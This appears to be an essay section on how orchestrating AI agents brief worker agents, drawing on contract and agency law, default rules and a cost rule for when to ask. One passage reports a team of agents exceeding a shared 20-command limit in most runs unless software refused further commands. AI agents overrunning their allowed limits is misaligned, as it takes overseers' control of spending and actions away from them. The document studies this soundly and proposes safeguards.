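Suppose the vending-machine firm asks a worker to order microcontrollers. A small lot costs $38,000 and a large one $57,000. The manager wants the large lot if the budget covers it and the small lot otherwise. The budget is either $40,000 or $60,000, with equal probability. The orchestrator has the figure but leaves it out of the brief, writing "order the largest lot that fits the budget" in both cases.

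The worker reads the same words either way, so its choice cannot depend on the real budget. Let q be the probability that it orders the large lot. With the smaller budget it is right with probability 1 − q, and with the larger budget it is right with probability q. Its overall chance of being right is

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever the value of q. Longer reasoning may change q, but it can't change the result. Nor can a second worker that reads the same brief, since the two have no more information together than either has alone.

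Heng's general result is that if k situations produce the same brief and no action is right in more than one of them, no method can guarantee a worst-case success rate above 1/k. A worker can do better on average if some situations are more likely than others. If four out of five such orders had the larger budget, always choosing the large lot would be right 80% of the time, though it would fail every time the budget was small. Incomplete briefs often appear to work, perhaps because the worker's guess fits the usual case.

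Briefly stating which of the two budgets applies removes the problem completely. If there are four possible budgets and each requires a different order, a hint that rules out two raises the best guaranteed success rate from one in four to one in two.

The argument's most important assumption is that the worker has no other source of information. If the worker can open the budget file or ask the orchestrator, what it learns is a new observation and the limit no longer applies. The argument also assumes that the situations produce exactly the same brief. An orchestrator with more money might ask for "a generous stock", and the worker could infer something about the budget from that wording.

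The other main assumption is that no single action is acceptable in both situations. If the manager had set only a spending limit, the small lot would have satisfied either budget. If the manager would also accept the worker stopping to report that the budget is missing, that is the right action in both situations, and a worker can always take it. Permission to stop therefore removes the dilemma but delays the work.

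The lost field name in Srivastava and colleagues' benchmark is not strictly a case of this kind, because the worker could have succeeded without knowing the name. Its program tried three possible names in turn, trying to find one action that would work in several situations, but it could have read whichever field held the document. Heng's limit applies only to the model reading the brief. A stronger worker cannot recover a fact that the brief and its other sources leave undetermined, but a stronger orchestrator may be less likely to omit the fact, as Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were.

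Heng tested the argument with 40 tasks about a shared setting that three teams kept changing. When the model could see the last change, it solved all 40. When the last change was hidden, three different histories looked the same to the model, and it solved between 12 and 17, about the number expected by chance. More reasoning, reviewing agents and majority votes did not help significantly. Adding one sentence that stated the hidden change brought the score back to 40. The low scores follow from the design of the tasks, so they are not independent support for the theorem. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the model could otherwise do the work.

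Workers that share a limit can exceed it even when they have complete information. In another of Heng's tests, a team of three agents was allowed 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs when the agents couldn't see the running total, and in four of five when they could. It stayed within the limit only when the surrounding software refused the twenty-first command. Similarly, if an orchestrator tells two workers that the budget is $40,000, each can place a $30,000 order that complies with its brief. The orchestrator has to give each worker a share of the budget or have one program approve all spending.

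Cognition's first principle, to pass on the full history, would often prevent situations that require different actions from producing the same brief, but it gives up the short context windows that make delegation attractive. Heng proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finding any sufficient set can be easier. The method is to look for two possible situations that require different actions but would produce the same brief, add a fact that distinguishes them, and repeat until no such pair remains. In a test on projects whose rules changed over time, this method kept the information sufficient with 28% of the resources needed to share every field. It works only if someone can list the possible situations in advance, which is feasible for budgets and field names but much harder for an open-ended request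 such as "research the semiconductor shortage".

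## How courts read unclear contract words

A brief can contain every fact the worker needs and still fail because one of its words has two meanings. Judges have long dealt with this problem in contracts. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposed using legal methods of drafting and interpretation to direct AI systems. Two disputed sales, one of cotton and one of chicken, show what those methods are and how much of them a worker could use.

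### Two ships called Peerless

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (Court of Exchequer, 1864), a seller agreed to supply 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller's cotton came on the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one.

The seller's lawyer argued that the choice of ship didn't matter, because the buyers had bought cotton and the ship's name meant only that the deal would end if the vessel sank. One of the judges, Pollock, replied that the case was like buying wine from a particular estate when two estates have the same name, and the court ruled for the buyers.

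The court decided only that the buyers' story, if true, was a defence, which the seller had disputed. The judges heard no witnesses and gave judgment in one sentence, without reasons. The usual explanation, which the linguist Sanford Schane gives in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, is that the court found "no consensus ad idem", or no agreement on the same thing. But that phrase came from the buyers' lawyer, shortly before the judges stopped him and gave judgment.

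Lawyers later turned the case into a rule. The judgment in *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc* traces that rule into the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow although it isn't legislation. Under section 20, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Formation*, there is no contract if the two sides attach materially different meanings to their words and neither knows, or has reason to know, what the other means. The result is the same if both know, or both have reason to know.

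Under Section 201, which appears in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, if only one side could have spotted the misunderstanding, the other side's meaning prevails. The loss falls on the side that could have prevented the misunderstanding by speaking up. If the seller had known that the buyers meant the October ship, and the buyers had never heard of a second Peerless, the contract would have been for cotton on the October ship.

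### What counts as chicken

In 1957 a New York company sold frozen chicken in two sizes to a Swiss company. The heavier birds were stewing chickens. The buyer had expected young birds, suitable for broiling and frying, and sued. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), Judge Friendly found both meanings of "chicken" in the dictionary, then considered several other kinds of evidence.

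| Evidence | What it consisted of | What the judge made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Text: the two sizes | The smaller birds had to be young, so the buyer argued that the larger ones did too | Unpersuasive, since an order for two sizes of apples could mix varieties |
| Text: "Grade A, Government Inspected" | Government regulations listed stewing chicken as one of six classes of chicken | Favoured the seller |
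| Negotiations | The seller asked the buyer's go-between what kind he wanted, and he answered "any kind of chickens" | Favoured the seller |
| Trade usage | Witnesses disagreed, and one of the buyer's own witnesses wrote "broiler" in his orders when he wanted young birds | Did not establish the narrow meaning |
| Price | Young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents a pound, and the contract price was 33 | Favoured the seller, whom the buyer could not have expected to sell at a loss |
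| Later conduct | The buyer let the second shipment go ahead after complaining about the first | No weight, because the buyer had kept protesting |

The buyer's strongest argument was trade usage. Because the seller had only just entered the poultry business, the buyer had to prove either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that it was so well established that anyone would have known of it, but the buyer could prove neither.

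Friendly accepted that the buyer might have wanted young birds but did not decide whether it had. Because the buyer was claiming a breach, it had to show that the contract used "chicken" in the narrow sense, and its evidence fell short. The judgment therefore establishes that the party claiming a breach loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it leaves open whether "chicken" meant any chicken.

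Schane attributes the survival of the chicken contract, and the failure of the cotton contract, to the evidence. Judge Friendly had cables, prices and witnesses, whereas nothing in *Raffles* favoured one ship over the other. The Restatement's illustration based on the chicken case instead finds no contract, which Schane thinks would be correct only if the judge had had nothing but the two dictionary meanings.

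Schane also points out that the two senses of "chicken" overlap, since a stewing chicken is still a chicken. If the buyer had ordered toy hens and received frozen birds, a court would probably have found no agreement. The vending-machine firm's "chips" are closer to the toy hens, because no potato chip is also a microcontroller. "The client" has two possible referents, so it is closer to "Peerless".

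### Interpretation and construction

Friendly compared cables and prices to work out what the words meant, which lawyers call interpretation. They distinguish it from construction, which is deciding the words' legal effect. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) describe the line between the two as the place where judges "stop reading and start deciding".

Klass (2020), in *Contracts, Constitutions, and Getting the Interpretation-Construction Distinction Right*, traces the distinction between interpretation and construction to an 1839 book by Francis Lieber. Lieber thought judges needed construction only when interpretation failed, for instance because a text contradicted itself or its author had not foreseen the case. Klass argues that judges always need construction. A court will refuse to enforce even a clearly stated wage if it is below the legal minimum. When a court does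 enforce the words as written, it does so because a legal rule gives them that effect.

Klass's version fits agents better. "Email the shortlist to the hospital" is clear, but a worker whose standing instructions forbid it to email clients still has to decide what to do. The worker needs a rule about which instruction takes priority, not clearer wording, because it already understands the sentence.

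### Text alone or text in context

Judges disagree about how much evidence from outside the contract they should consider. Under the plain meaning rule, a judge who finds a contract complete and clear on its face gives the words their ordinary meaning and does not consider evidence of the negotiations. Friendly's approach fits that rule because he looked beyond the contract only after finding "chicken" ambiguous. Under the Restatement, judges consider the circumstances from the start, even if the words look clear.

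One of its illustrations is a restaurant lease that makes the tenant pay for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". In ordinary usage "fuel" does not include electricity, so the landlord pays for electricity. If local restaurants use the word to cover electricity, the tenant may have to pay. But the lease might also require a tenant who installs an electric range to fit a special meter and pay for the power it uses. That clause would be unnecessary if "fuel" already covered electricity, so the parties evidently did not adopt the local usage, and the best reading is again that "fuel" excludes electricity.

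Considering context can correct a mistaken first reading, but it takes time and gives the parties more to argue about. Klass reports a defence of the plain meaning rule which holds that experienced businesses that make many contracts care less about accuracy in each case than about cheap, predictable results. They can also draft with the rule in mind. Most American courts have traditionally kept to the text, while most scholars prefer using context.

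A worker that receives only a brief has to rely on the text alone, whether or not that suits the job. The defence of the plain meaning rule assumes the writer knows the reader will have nothing else. Orchestrators often don't write with this in mind, as with the earlier brief that never named the field holding the document. Unless the orchestrator drafts the brief carefully, the worker gets the disadvantages of textual reading and few of its benefits.

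### Five canons

Judges also use canons, which are rules of thumb for choosing between readings. Open Casebook lists twenty, and the table explains five of them. The example for reading the contract as a whole comes from the Restatement, and the other examples are invented.

| Canon | Contract wording | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Specific terms outweigh general ones | A lease bans "animals", but another clause allows "one cat" | The tenant may keep a cat |
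| A list limits its general words | A farm policy covers "cattle, sheep, pigs and other animals" | It covers goats but not the farmer's parrot |
| Expressing one thing excludes others | A house sale includes "the oven and the fridge" | The seller keeps the washing machine |
| Read the whole together | One clause makes a broker's commission due on signing, another on transfer of the property | The commission is due once both have happened |
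| Read against the drafter | An insurer's policy covers "storm damage" without making clear whether that includes flooding | The policy covers flooding caused by a storm |

The classic objection is that canons conflict, so a judge can choose the result first and then find a canon to support it. The American law professor Karl Llewellyn made this point famous in 1950 by pairing canons for reading statutes with opposing ones. Open Casebook's list has the same weakness. One canon gives words their ordinary meaning, another gives them their trade meaning, and the buyer and seller of the chickens could each have cited one. A later general clause can also conflict with an earlier specific one, and the list has a canon supporting each.

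The Restatement's comments offer a reply to Llewellyn: canons are only guides, they apply only when more than one reading is reasonable, and they give way to evidence of what the parties meant. Two canons can therefore conflict, as two witnesses can, without discrediting the use of canons. This is a fair defence, but much of Llewellyn's point still holds, because canons cannot settle a hard case when there is no other evidence. An isolated worker often has no other evidence of what its instructions mean.

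Canons might still make readers more consistent. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave language models interpretive instructions modelled on legal canons and had them judge whether behaviour complied with written rules. They used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured disagreement by entropy. For a yes-or-no judgment,

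H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of readers who answer yes. Entropy is 0 when all of them agree and 1 when they split evenly. The instructions reduced it significantly. This is encouraging for a system in which several workers read the same brief, but agreement is not accuracy. If every worker reads "chips" as snacks, entropy is zero and the firm still has no microcontrollers.

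### Applying the canons to the vending-machine request

Suppose the orchestrator's brief asks for suppliers of "circuit boards, voltage regulators, chips and other parts". The neighbouring words make it almost certain that "chips" means electronic chips. The list also limits "other parts", which would cover resistors but probably not the machines' steel doors. If the orchestrator attaches a parts list, reading it together with the brief also helps, because the Restatement treats all the writings in one transaction as a single text. The manager's remark about a microcontroller shortage would also count as context, but the worker never receives it.

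The canons of interpretation are of little help with "find chip suppliers" because the instruction has no surrounding text. One canon gives technical words their technical meaning when they are used in a technical field, but this firm both builds machines and sells snacks. Reading the instruction against its drafter, the orchestrator, does not help either, since neither sense of "chip" disadvantages the orchestrator.

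Other references in the brief help identify "the client". If the brief says "you may write to the hospital's purchasing office", the canon that expressing one thing excludes others suggests that the worker may not write to the university. If the brief says to keep "our clients" informed but to send prices "only to the hospital", the more specific instruction governs prices.

If neither organisation appears anywhere else, the worker is in much the same position as the judges in *Raffles*. Schane suggests that a court would prefer a famous ship to an obscure one of the same name. Someone who wins a voyage on the QE2 can expect the ocean liner, even if the organiser also owns a motorboat called QE2. A worker might similarly assume that "the client" means the firm's largest client. That guess would be reasonable for a draft but not for sending an email. Sending nothing and asking which client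 is meant is the nearest equivalent of finding no contract.

### Why a brief is not a contract

The canons courts use to interpret contracts are more useful for choosing between two readings than for noticing that there are two. Courts usually read a contract after something has gone wrong, when each side has already argued for its own meaning. A worker reads its instructions before anything has happened, with nobody there to argue for a second meaning, so it has to notice the ambiguity itself.

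The worker has an advantage over the judge, who has to declare a winner, because it can ask before it acts. People in the chicken case also asked. When one of the seller's suppliers received an inquiry for "chickens", he asked whether the seller wanted fowl or frying chickens. The seller put its own question to the buyer's go-between, who was working from a cable and answered "any kind of chickens". That answer was wrong if the buyer wanted young birds, and asking did not prevent the lawsuit. An orchestrator that passes on a manager's request is a similar go-between, and if it has misunderstood the request, its answers may mislead the worker.

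The two kinds of reader also have different aims. Contract law protects people who rely on a reasonable reading. In *Embry v. Hargadine*, a 1907 Missouri case that Open Casebook reprints, an employee said he would leave unless he got a contract for another year. By his account, the company's president told him to go ahead, get his salesmen out and not worry. The court held that this renewed the contract if the employee took it that way and a reasonable person would have too, whatever the president privately intended. A similar rule would not help the vending-machine firm, which still needs microcontrollers even if "snacks" was a reasonable reading of the brief.

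A brief is closer to a command than to a contract, and Klass says the recipient of a command has to work out the commander's choice. Lieber's best-known example is a small delegation in which a housekeeper tells a servant to "fetch some soupmeat". The instruction is usually clear enough because the two share assumptions about the errand, which an isolated worker and its orchestrator may not.

These differences affect some canons more than others. The canons on lists and on reading the whole text describe how people ordinarily use language, so they don't depend on a dispute or on opposed interests. The preference for specific terms also generally applies. The Restatement justifies it on the grounds that people often write general language without thinking of exceptions, and pay closer attention when they write specific terms. That is probably true of models trained on human writing, though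 this is worth testing. But the canon is risky when the general term is a constraint. If a brief includes "send nothing to clients before legal approves" and later "email the hospital the shortlist today", the second line could be a deliberate exception or an oversight, so the worker should ask.

The canon that expressing one thing excludes others is weaker in a brief than in a contract. It relies on the assumption that the writer considered the alternatives and left them out on purpose, but orchestrators often omit things by accident. A brief that names two supplier directories may not be meant to rule out a third. The canon is safer for permissions. If the brief allows the worker to contact the hospital and the worker wrongly infers that it may not contact the university, the usual result is a delay.

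The rule that unclear words are read against whoever drafted them loses most of its justification when experienced parties negotiate the wording as equals. The rule is central to insurance law, but Leib and Thel (2016) find that lawyers have assumed it is relevant to contracts in general without examining that assumption carefully. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case (Open Casebook), a developer's rent depended on whether he had developed all of a property by a certain date. One lot had roads, water and sewers but no building, and the contract was unclear about whether that counted as developed. The trial judge resolved the ambiguity against the developer as the drafter and awarded the landowner $93,695.75. The appeal court reversed the decision because two experienced parties had negotiated the clause as equals, and it sent the case back to establish whether either had known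 what the other meant.

The appeal court treated the canon as a rule of construction, not a way of finding out what the parties meant. It justified the canon on the grounds that whoever chooses the words is likely to have protected their own interests, is more likely to have known that the words were uncertain, and may have left them obscure on purpose. An orchestrator that shares the worker's aim has no separate interest to protect and nothing to gain from obscurity. It may well have information that would expose the ambiguity, but that is a reason to ask it, not to read its words against it. Applied to "under budget", the canon could even lead a worker to favour the higher of two possible limits, leaving the user to bear the consequences of the orchestrator's poor drafting.

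A ruling against an insurer also gives insurers a reason to write clearer policies. A failed brief does not improve the briefs an orchestrator writes in later runs unless a developer changes its instructions or trains it on the failure. The canon makes more sense when the two agents work for different firms, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating a supply contract. Those agents have opposed interests, and the one that drafts a clause may benefit from leaving it unclear.

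## How contract law fills gaps

A handoff may omit something the worker needs, such as the budget, and working out what "chips" means won't supply it. Courts face the same problem when a contract omits a price or a delivery date, and they fill such gaps using rules separate from those for interpreting ambiguous words.

### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't intend the seller to have to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to have to pay if the peas are rotten, but the promise states neither exception. Economists call a contract complete only if it settles what each side must do in every possible situation, and real contracts almost never do.

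Contracts have gaps partly because a clause about a rare event can cost more to negotiate than it will save. People also fail to imagine some events. They leave out other terms because those terms depend on facts no court could verify at a reasonable cost, such as how hard a salesman tried. The parties may also leave a point open deliberately, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or because insisting on it would end the talks. One side may also keep quiet to protect a secret. For example, a buyer who asks for a clause on late delivery reveals how much a delay would hurt.

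Most of these reasons apply to briefs. An orchestrator keeps a brief short to save space, does not foresee that a supplier will demand a deposit, and cannot check from a report whether a supplier is "reliable". It may deliberately let the worker choose where to search. Secrecy is the exception, since an orchestrator and its worker normally serve the same user. All these gaps look alike to the worker. If the brief has no delivery date, the worker can't tell whether the orchestrator forgot to include one or would accept any date.

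### Defaults, penalty defaults and fixed rules

A default rule is a term that the law supplies when the parties have not agreed otherwise. The obvious choice is the term most parties would have wanted, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. It saves those parties from having to write the term down. If an American contract for goods omits the price, for example, a court can supply a reasonable one.

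Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap with a term that at least one party would dislike, which they called a penalty default. Its purpose is to make that party ask for a different term and so reveal information to the other side or to the court. In their example, American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract for goods that omits the quantity, as though the parties had agreed on zero. Since a contract for zero goods is no use to either side, buyers and sellers write the quantity down, which takes them far less effort than it would take a court to work it out afterwards.

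Ayres and Gertner distinguished both kinds of default from immutable rules, which the parties cannot change by agreement. The duty to perform a contract in good faith is an immutable rule. They thought such rules were justified only where a freely chosen term would harm an outsider or a party unable to protect itself.

| Rule | Example in contract law | Possible rule for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian default | no price stated: a reasonable price | no format stated: a table with a source for each supplier |
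| Penalty default | no quantity stated: no enforceable sale | no budget stated: spend nothing |
| Immutable rule | good faith, whatever the contract provides | no email to a client without legal approval, whatever the brief contains |

In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone describes a group of theories based on consent, which rival those that judge defaults by their economic effects. Under the consent theories, the law may pursue other aims when it fills a gap, as long as the parties stay free to set their own terms.

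### A broken shaft and a silent customer

The standard illustration of a penalty default is the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A crank shaft broke at a mill in Gloucester, and the owners paid the carrier Pickford £2 4s to take it to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. According to Glosdocs' *Hadley v Baxendale*, a local history of the case, the shaft arrived five working days late. The owners wanted about £125 for profits lost while the mill stood idle. Pickford offered £25, and a jury awarded £50.

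The court ordered a new trial and limited what the jury could award. A party that breaks a contract owes the losses that follow in the usual course of things, plus any unusual losses that both sides could have expected when they made the contract. The judges thought a late shaft would not normally stop a mill, since the miller might have a spare. The owners could recover their lost profits only if they had told Pickford about their special circumstances.

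A hypothetical example shows why this rule encourages people to share information. Suppose 100 millers send shafts by carrier. A late shaft costs 90 of them £10 each and the other ten, who have no spare, £200 each. With ordinary handling, 5% of shafts are late. For an extra £3, the carrier can use a special messenger, which cuts the risk to 1%. The messenger saves an ordinary miller an average of 40p (4% of £10), which is less than the extra charge, but it saves a miller without a spare £8 (4% of £200). The carrier therefore needs to know which millers have no spare.

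Assume that competition keeps the carrier's charges equal to its expected costs. If it owes full damages to everyone, it has to spread the expected bill over all the millers who look alike:

5% × (0.9 × £10 + 0.1 × £200) = £1.45 each

A miller without a spare who stays silent pays £1.45 and gets full compensation for any delay. A miller who discloses having no spare pays £5, which covers the messenger (£3) and the remaining risk (1% × £200 = £2). So the miller keeps quiet, and the carrier never sends the messenger.

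Under the *Hadley* rule, a miller who stays silent can recover at most £10. The carrier charges 50p for that risk, and the miller bears the other £190 of any loss, which averages £9.50 at a 5% chance of loss. Silence now costs the miller £10 in total, while disclosure still costs £5.

| Expected cost to a miller without a spare | Stays silent | Discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Full damages for everyone | £1.45 | £5.00 |
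| Ordinary damages unless told (*Hadley*) | £10.00 | £5.00 |

Ordinary millers could also speak up under the full-damages rule, because proving that they are ordinary would lower their price. But then 90 millers would have to speak up instead of ten. The *Hadley* rule doesn't always work either. If the carrier has no competitors, it may respond to a disclosure by raising its price towards £10, so the miller gains little by disclosing.

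The history of the case fits the theory poorly. In the published facts, a servant of the mill told Pickford's clerk that the mill had stopped, yet the judges decided the case on the assumption that nobody had told the carrier. In *Victoria Laundry v. Newman* in 1949, the Court of Appeal concluded that the published report was misleading on this point. According to the teaching notes that Chicago-Kent College of Law publishes with the judgment, the judges showed only that a miller *might* have a spare shaft and then treated this as the normal case. Neither problem affects the arithmetic, which requires only that the silent party bears the loss, knows the rule and can speak up with little effort.

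### The case for supplying fewer terms

Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), argued that courts and legislatures should supply few defaults for contracts between businesses. A default saves money only if it suits many different deals. A precise rule that suits grain merchants will probably not suit software firms, which will then pay lawyers to remove it from their contracts. A looser standard, such as "reasonable" delivery, fits more deals, but it leaves the outcome to a court that knows less about the trade than the parties do, and it gives whichever side is losing money a reason to argue that its own conduct was reasonable. Businesses can write their own terms and reuse them, so Schwartz and Scott would have courts mainly enforce what the parties wrote. Their later article on the limits of state-created defaults examined penalty defaults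 as well as majoritarian ones.

Some gaps may have no good term to fill them. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that a price only divides the gains between buyer and seller, so when it is missing, no single figure is the most efficient. Ben-Shahar explores filling such gaps in favour of the party with more bargaining power. That doesn't help a worker whose instructions leave out the budget, because it isn't bargaining with the manager, but it faces a similar difficulty in that no standard figure would suit most purchases.

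The strength of the rest of the objection depends on who writes the default. A company that sells one model to thousands of customers is roughly in the position of a legislature, and any detailed rule it builds in will annoy many of them. But the vending-machine firm's purchases resemble one another, so a line in its standing instructions such as "delivery within 30 days unless the brief sets another date" could be right nearly every time. Schwartz and Scott also assume careful parties with lawyers, whereas orchestrators leave things out by accident, and a worker with no default then has to make one up.

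### The vase in the robot's path

The people involved in everyday agreements fill most of the gaps themselves, and courts fill very few. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think machines lack this ability. They borrow an example in which a robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room. After the robot is trained, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even if their contract didn't mention it.

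Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that when a person is hired to move boxes, the contract contains more than its written terms. Courts, employers and neighbours would all treat breaking a vase along the way as wrong. The person can predict this and expects to lose money or reputation, or to feel guilty, if it happens. The employer can predict it too, which makes it safe to hire someone on a two-line agreement. Designers can't list every such rule for a robot, just as the parties can't list them all in a contract. Telling the robot to have as little effect as possible doesn't solve this, because the boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must be able to predict what a community would condemn and have a reason to avoid doing it.

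Nay later proposed law as a source for that knowledge. Court decisions and statutes record how a society has settled disputes that nobody foresaw. Broad legal standards, such as a trustee's duty to act in someone else's interest, also show how people extend an instruction to new situations. Nay prefers law to opinion surveys or developers' beliefs because it has democratic backing, though he concedes that it partly reflects who has held power.

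The objection is weaker now, more because the technology has changed than because of this proposal. The 2018 argument concerned systems that learned their goals from a reward function. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, and a current model told to move boxes can normally infer that it should avoid the vase. A model may still fail to follow a norm it has learned, but unfamiliarity with common norms is no longer the main problem.

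Ignorance of local facts is still a problem. Everyone in the vending-machine firm may know that purchases over $10,000 need two quotes, or that the hospital hates phone calls, but a worker with an isolated context window doesn't. Nor could it work out the budget from general knowledge. The mutual predictability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe is also weaker than it looks, because an orchestrator and a worker running on the same model may well fill a gap in the same way, but the manager, whose money it is, might have filled it differently.

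### Orders that an agent could read two ways

The law of agency, which covers a person or firm (the agent) acting for another (the principal), fits delegation better than the law of sales does. The leading case on unclear orders is the House of Lords' *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). A merchant in Liverpool ordered 500 tons of sugar from commission agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons at his price, and shipped that. He refused it, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of about 500 tons. But his order could also be read as letting the agents send the sugar in several ships as they obtained it, and the House of Lords ruled for the agents.

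A later decision from Ceylon, *Majeed v. Weiss*, restates the principle. If an order has two possible readings and the agent honestly and fairly acts on one, the principal can't avoid responsibility by saying he meant the other. The American judge Bushrod Washington had given the reason in *Courcier v. Ritter* (1825): the loss should fall on the person who wrote imprecisely.

Washington was much stricter about clear orders. A Philadelphia merchant had told his agent in France to sell some coffee "immediately on arrival". The agent waited for a better market and sold at 1.17 francs a pound, although there was evidence of sales above 4 francs soon after the coffee landed. The agent's lawyers argued that no merchant wants his goods sold at a loss. Washington told the jury that a clear order allows no exception for good intentions, because otherwise a principal could never rely on one. The California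 Civil Code's 1872 provision *Power to disobey instructions* is a little more flexible, allowing an agent to disobey when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to ask.

Whether an agent had time to ask what an instruction meant has mattered more as communication has become easier. A letter to Mauritius took weeks, and the sugar agents would have lost the market while they waited for a reply. In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1970), the escrow company could have asked by telephone. It was holding the proceeds of a land sale, and a divorced father had told it to pay his share of each monthly instalment to his former wife as child support. When the buyers paid off everything they owed at once, the company sent the former wife $9,749.31. A year later the father discovered that the children had been in foster care, and tried to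 stop payments that the company had already made.

The trial judge ruled for the company, and the appeal court reversed. The instructions had been workable while money arrived monthly, but the early payment made it unclear what the father wanted. The court quoted the Restatement (Second) of Agency, under which an agent that should realise its instructions could be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has to get clearer ones before it acts. *Ireland v. Livingston* protects only an agent who had no reason to notice the ambiguity. The English judge Robert Goff took a similar position in *European Asian Bank v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), saying that an agent who sees an obvious ambiguity may well have to ask for clarification if there is time, especially with modern communications.

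Checking an order before acting on it can be a proper way to carry it out. i-law, a legal publisher, summarises a case in which charterers ordered a ship back to the port of Chalna. The master exchanged cables with them and turned back only after confirming that they still wanted him to and that the water was deep enough. The judge held that the delay was justified because some orders call for immediate action but others call for thought.

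None of this requires checking everything. English law on bank payments involves the same three roles as a handoff: a customer, someone acting for the customer, and a bank that carries out the instruction. In *Philipp v. Barclays Bank*, the UK Supreme Court explained that the bank's duty to make inquiries in these cases arises when it has reason for suspicion. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), an article on later decisions, confirms that banks have no general duty to investigate regardless of what they know. A worker could follow the same rule and query an orchestrator's brief when something in it suggests that the user did not authorise the step.

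Courts are less lenient with intermediaries who create an ambiguity. The House of Lords (1927) decided a case in which buyers had told their bank to pay a seller in Batavia only against a quality certificate from "experts". The instruction went by cable, in a code whose word for "expert" could be singular or plural. The bank abroad paid on one expert's certificate, and the seller turned out to be a fraud. The buyers did not have to reimburse the bank that had paid out, because their own instruction was clear. An orchestrator that shortens "microcontrollers" to "chips" is in the bank's position, because it makes a clear instruction ambiguous.

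The firm can use these cases to judge when guessing is no longer acceptable. Their rulings on who pays are little help, since neither program has its own money.

### When a worker should ask

The cases leave that point rather loose, but a simple calculation makes it more exact. Let p be the chance that the worker's guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Guessing costs p × L on average. Asking costs c, if the answer is correct. The worker should therefore ask when

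p × L > c

The American judge Learned Hand used an inequality of the same form in 1947 to decide when failing to take a precaution is negligent. In the escrow case, even a 1% chance of paying the wrong person would have justified a telephone call costing up to $97.

Suppose past orders suggest an 80% chance that the budget in the earlier example is $60,000 rather than $40,000. Asking the manager costs $5 in time and delay. If the worker is only drafting a shortlist, a wrong guess means repeating a search, at a cost of perhaps $20. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $20 = $4, which is less than the cost of asking, so the worker should assume $60,000 and carry on. It should also state the assumption at the top of its report. Otherwise the orchestrator may place an order based on the list, and a wrong guess would then cost much more than $20.

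Now suppose the worker is placing an order that the supplier will not cancel. As before, the large lot costs $57,000 and the small one $38,000. Buying the large lot on a $40,000 budget does $6,000 of damage. Buying the small lot when the manager could have afforded the large one costs $500 for a second delivery.

| Action | If the budget is $40,000 (20%) | If the budget is $60,000 (80%) | Average cost |
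|---|---|---|---|
| Order the large lot | $6,000 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Order the small lot | $0 | $500 | $400 |
| Ask, then order | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Asking is clearly best. The table also shows that the most likely guess is not always the best one. The worker is 80% sure that the budget is $60,000, but ordering the small lot has the lower expected cost because a mistake would cost much less. The worker should therefore compare asking with ordering the small lot, and ask if asking costs less than $400. Decision theorists call this $400 the expected value of perfect information. If the manager is away for a week and waiting would cost $600, the worker should order the small lot.

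Answers can be wrong, as the go-between's may have been in the chicken case. A question is worth less if the person who replies is guessing too, so a worker would do better to ask the manager rather than an orchestrator that never had the figure. Several small gaps can also justify a question that none of them would justify alone. Three gaps with an expected loss of $4 each add up to $12, while one message asking about all three can cost little more than $5.

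The formula's weak point is p, the chance of error. A worker that hasn't noticed a gap in effect sets p at zero, so the formula will never lead it to ask. If the worker has noticed the gap, a precise estimate of p matters less for irreversible acts than for drafts. For example, if wrongly ordering the large lot would lose $6,000 and a question costs $5, asking is better than ordering whenever the chance of error exceeds about one in 1,200.

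### No permission unless the brief grants it

A designer who does not trust the worker's estimates can use a penalty default instead. Under this rule, the worker may not spend money, contact anyone outside the firm or delete anything unless its brief explicitly allows it. If the brief states no budget, the budget is zero, just as a missing quantity in a contract means no sale. To have the worker buy the microcontrollers, the orchestrator has to state a spending limit, which takes only a few words.

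The default should cover only acts that are hard to undo. If it also covered searches and drafts, the worker would constantly stop over risks of $4. For the acts it does cover, having the purchasing software reject any order without a limit is safer than relying on the worker to remember the rule.

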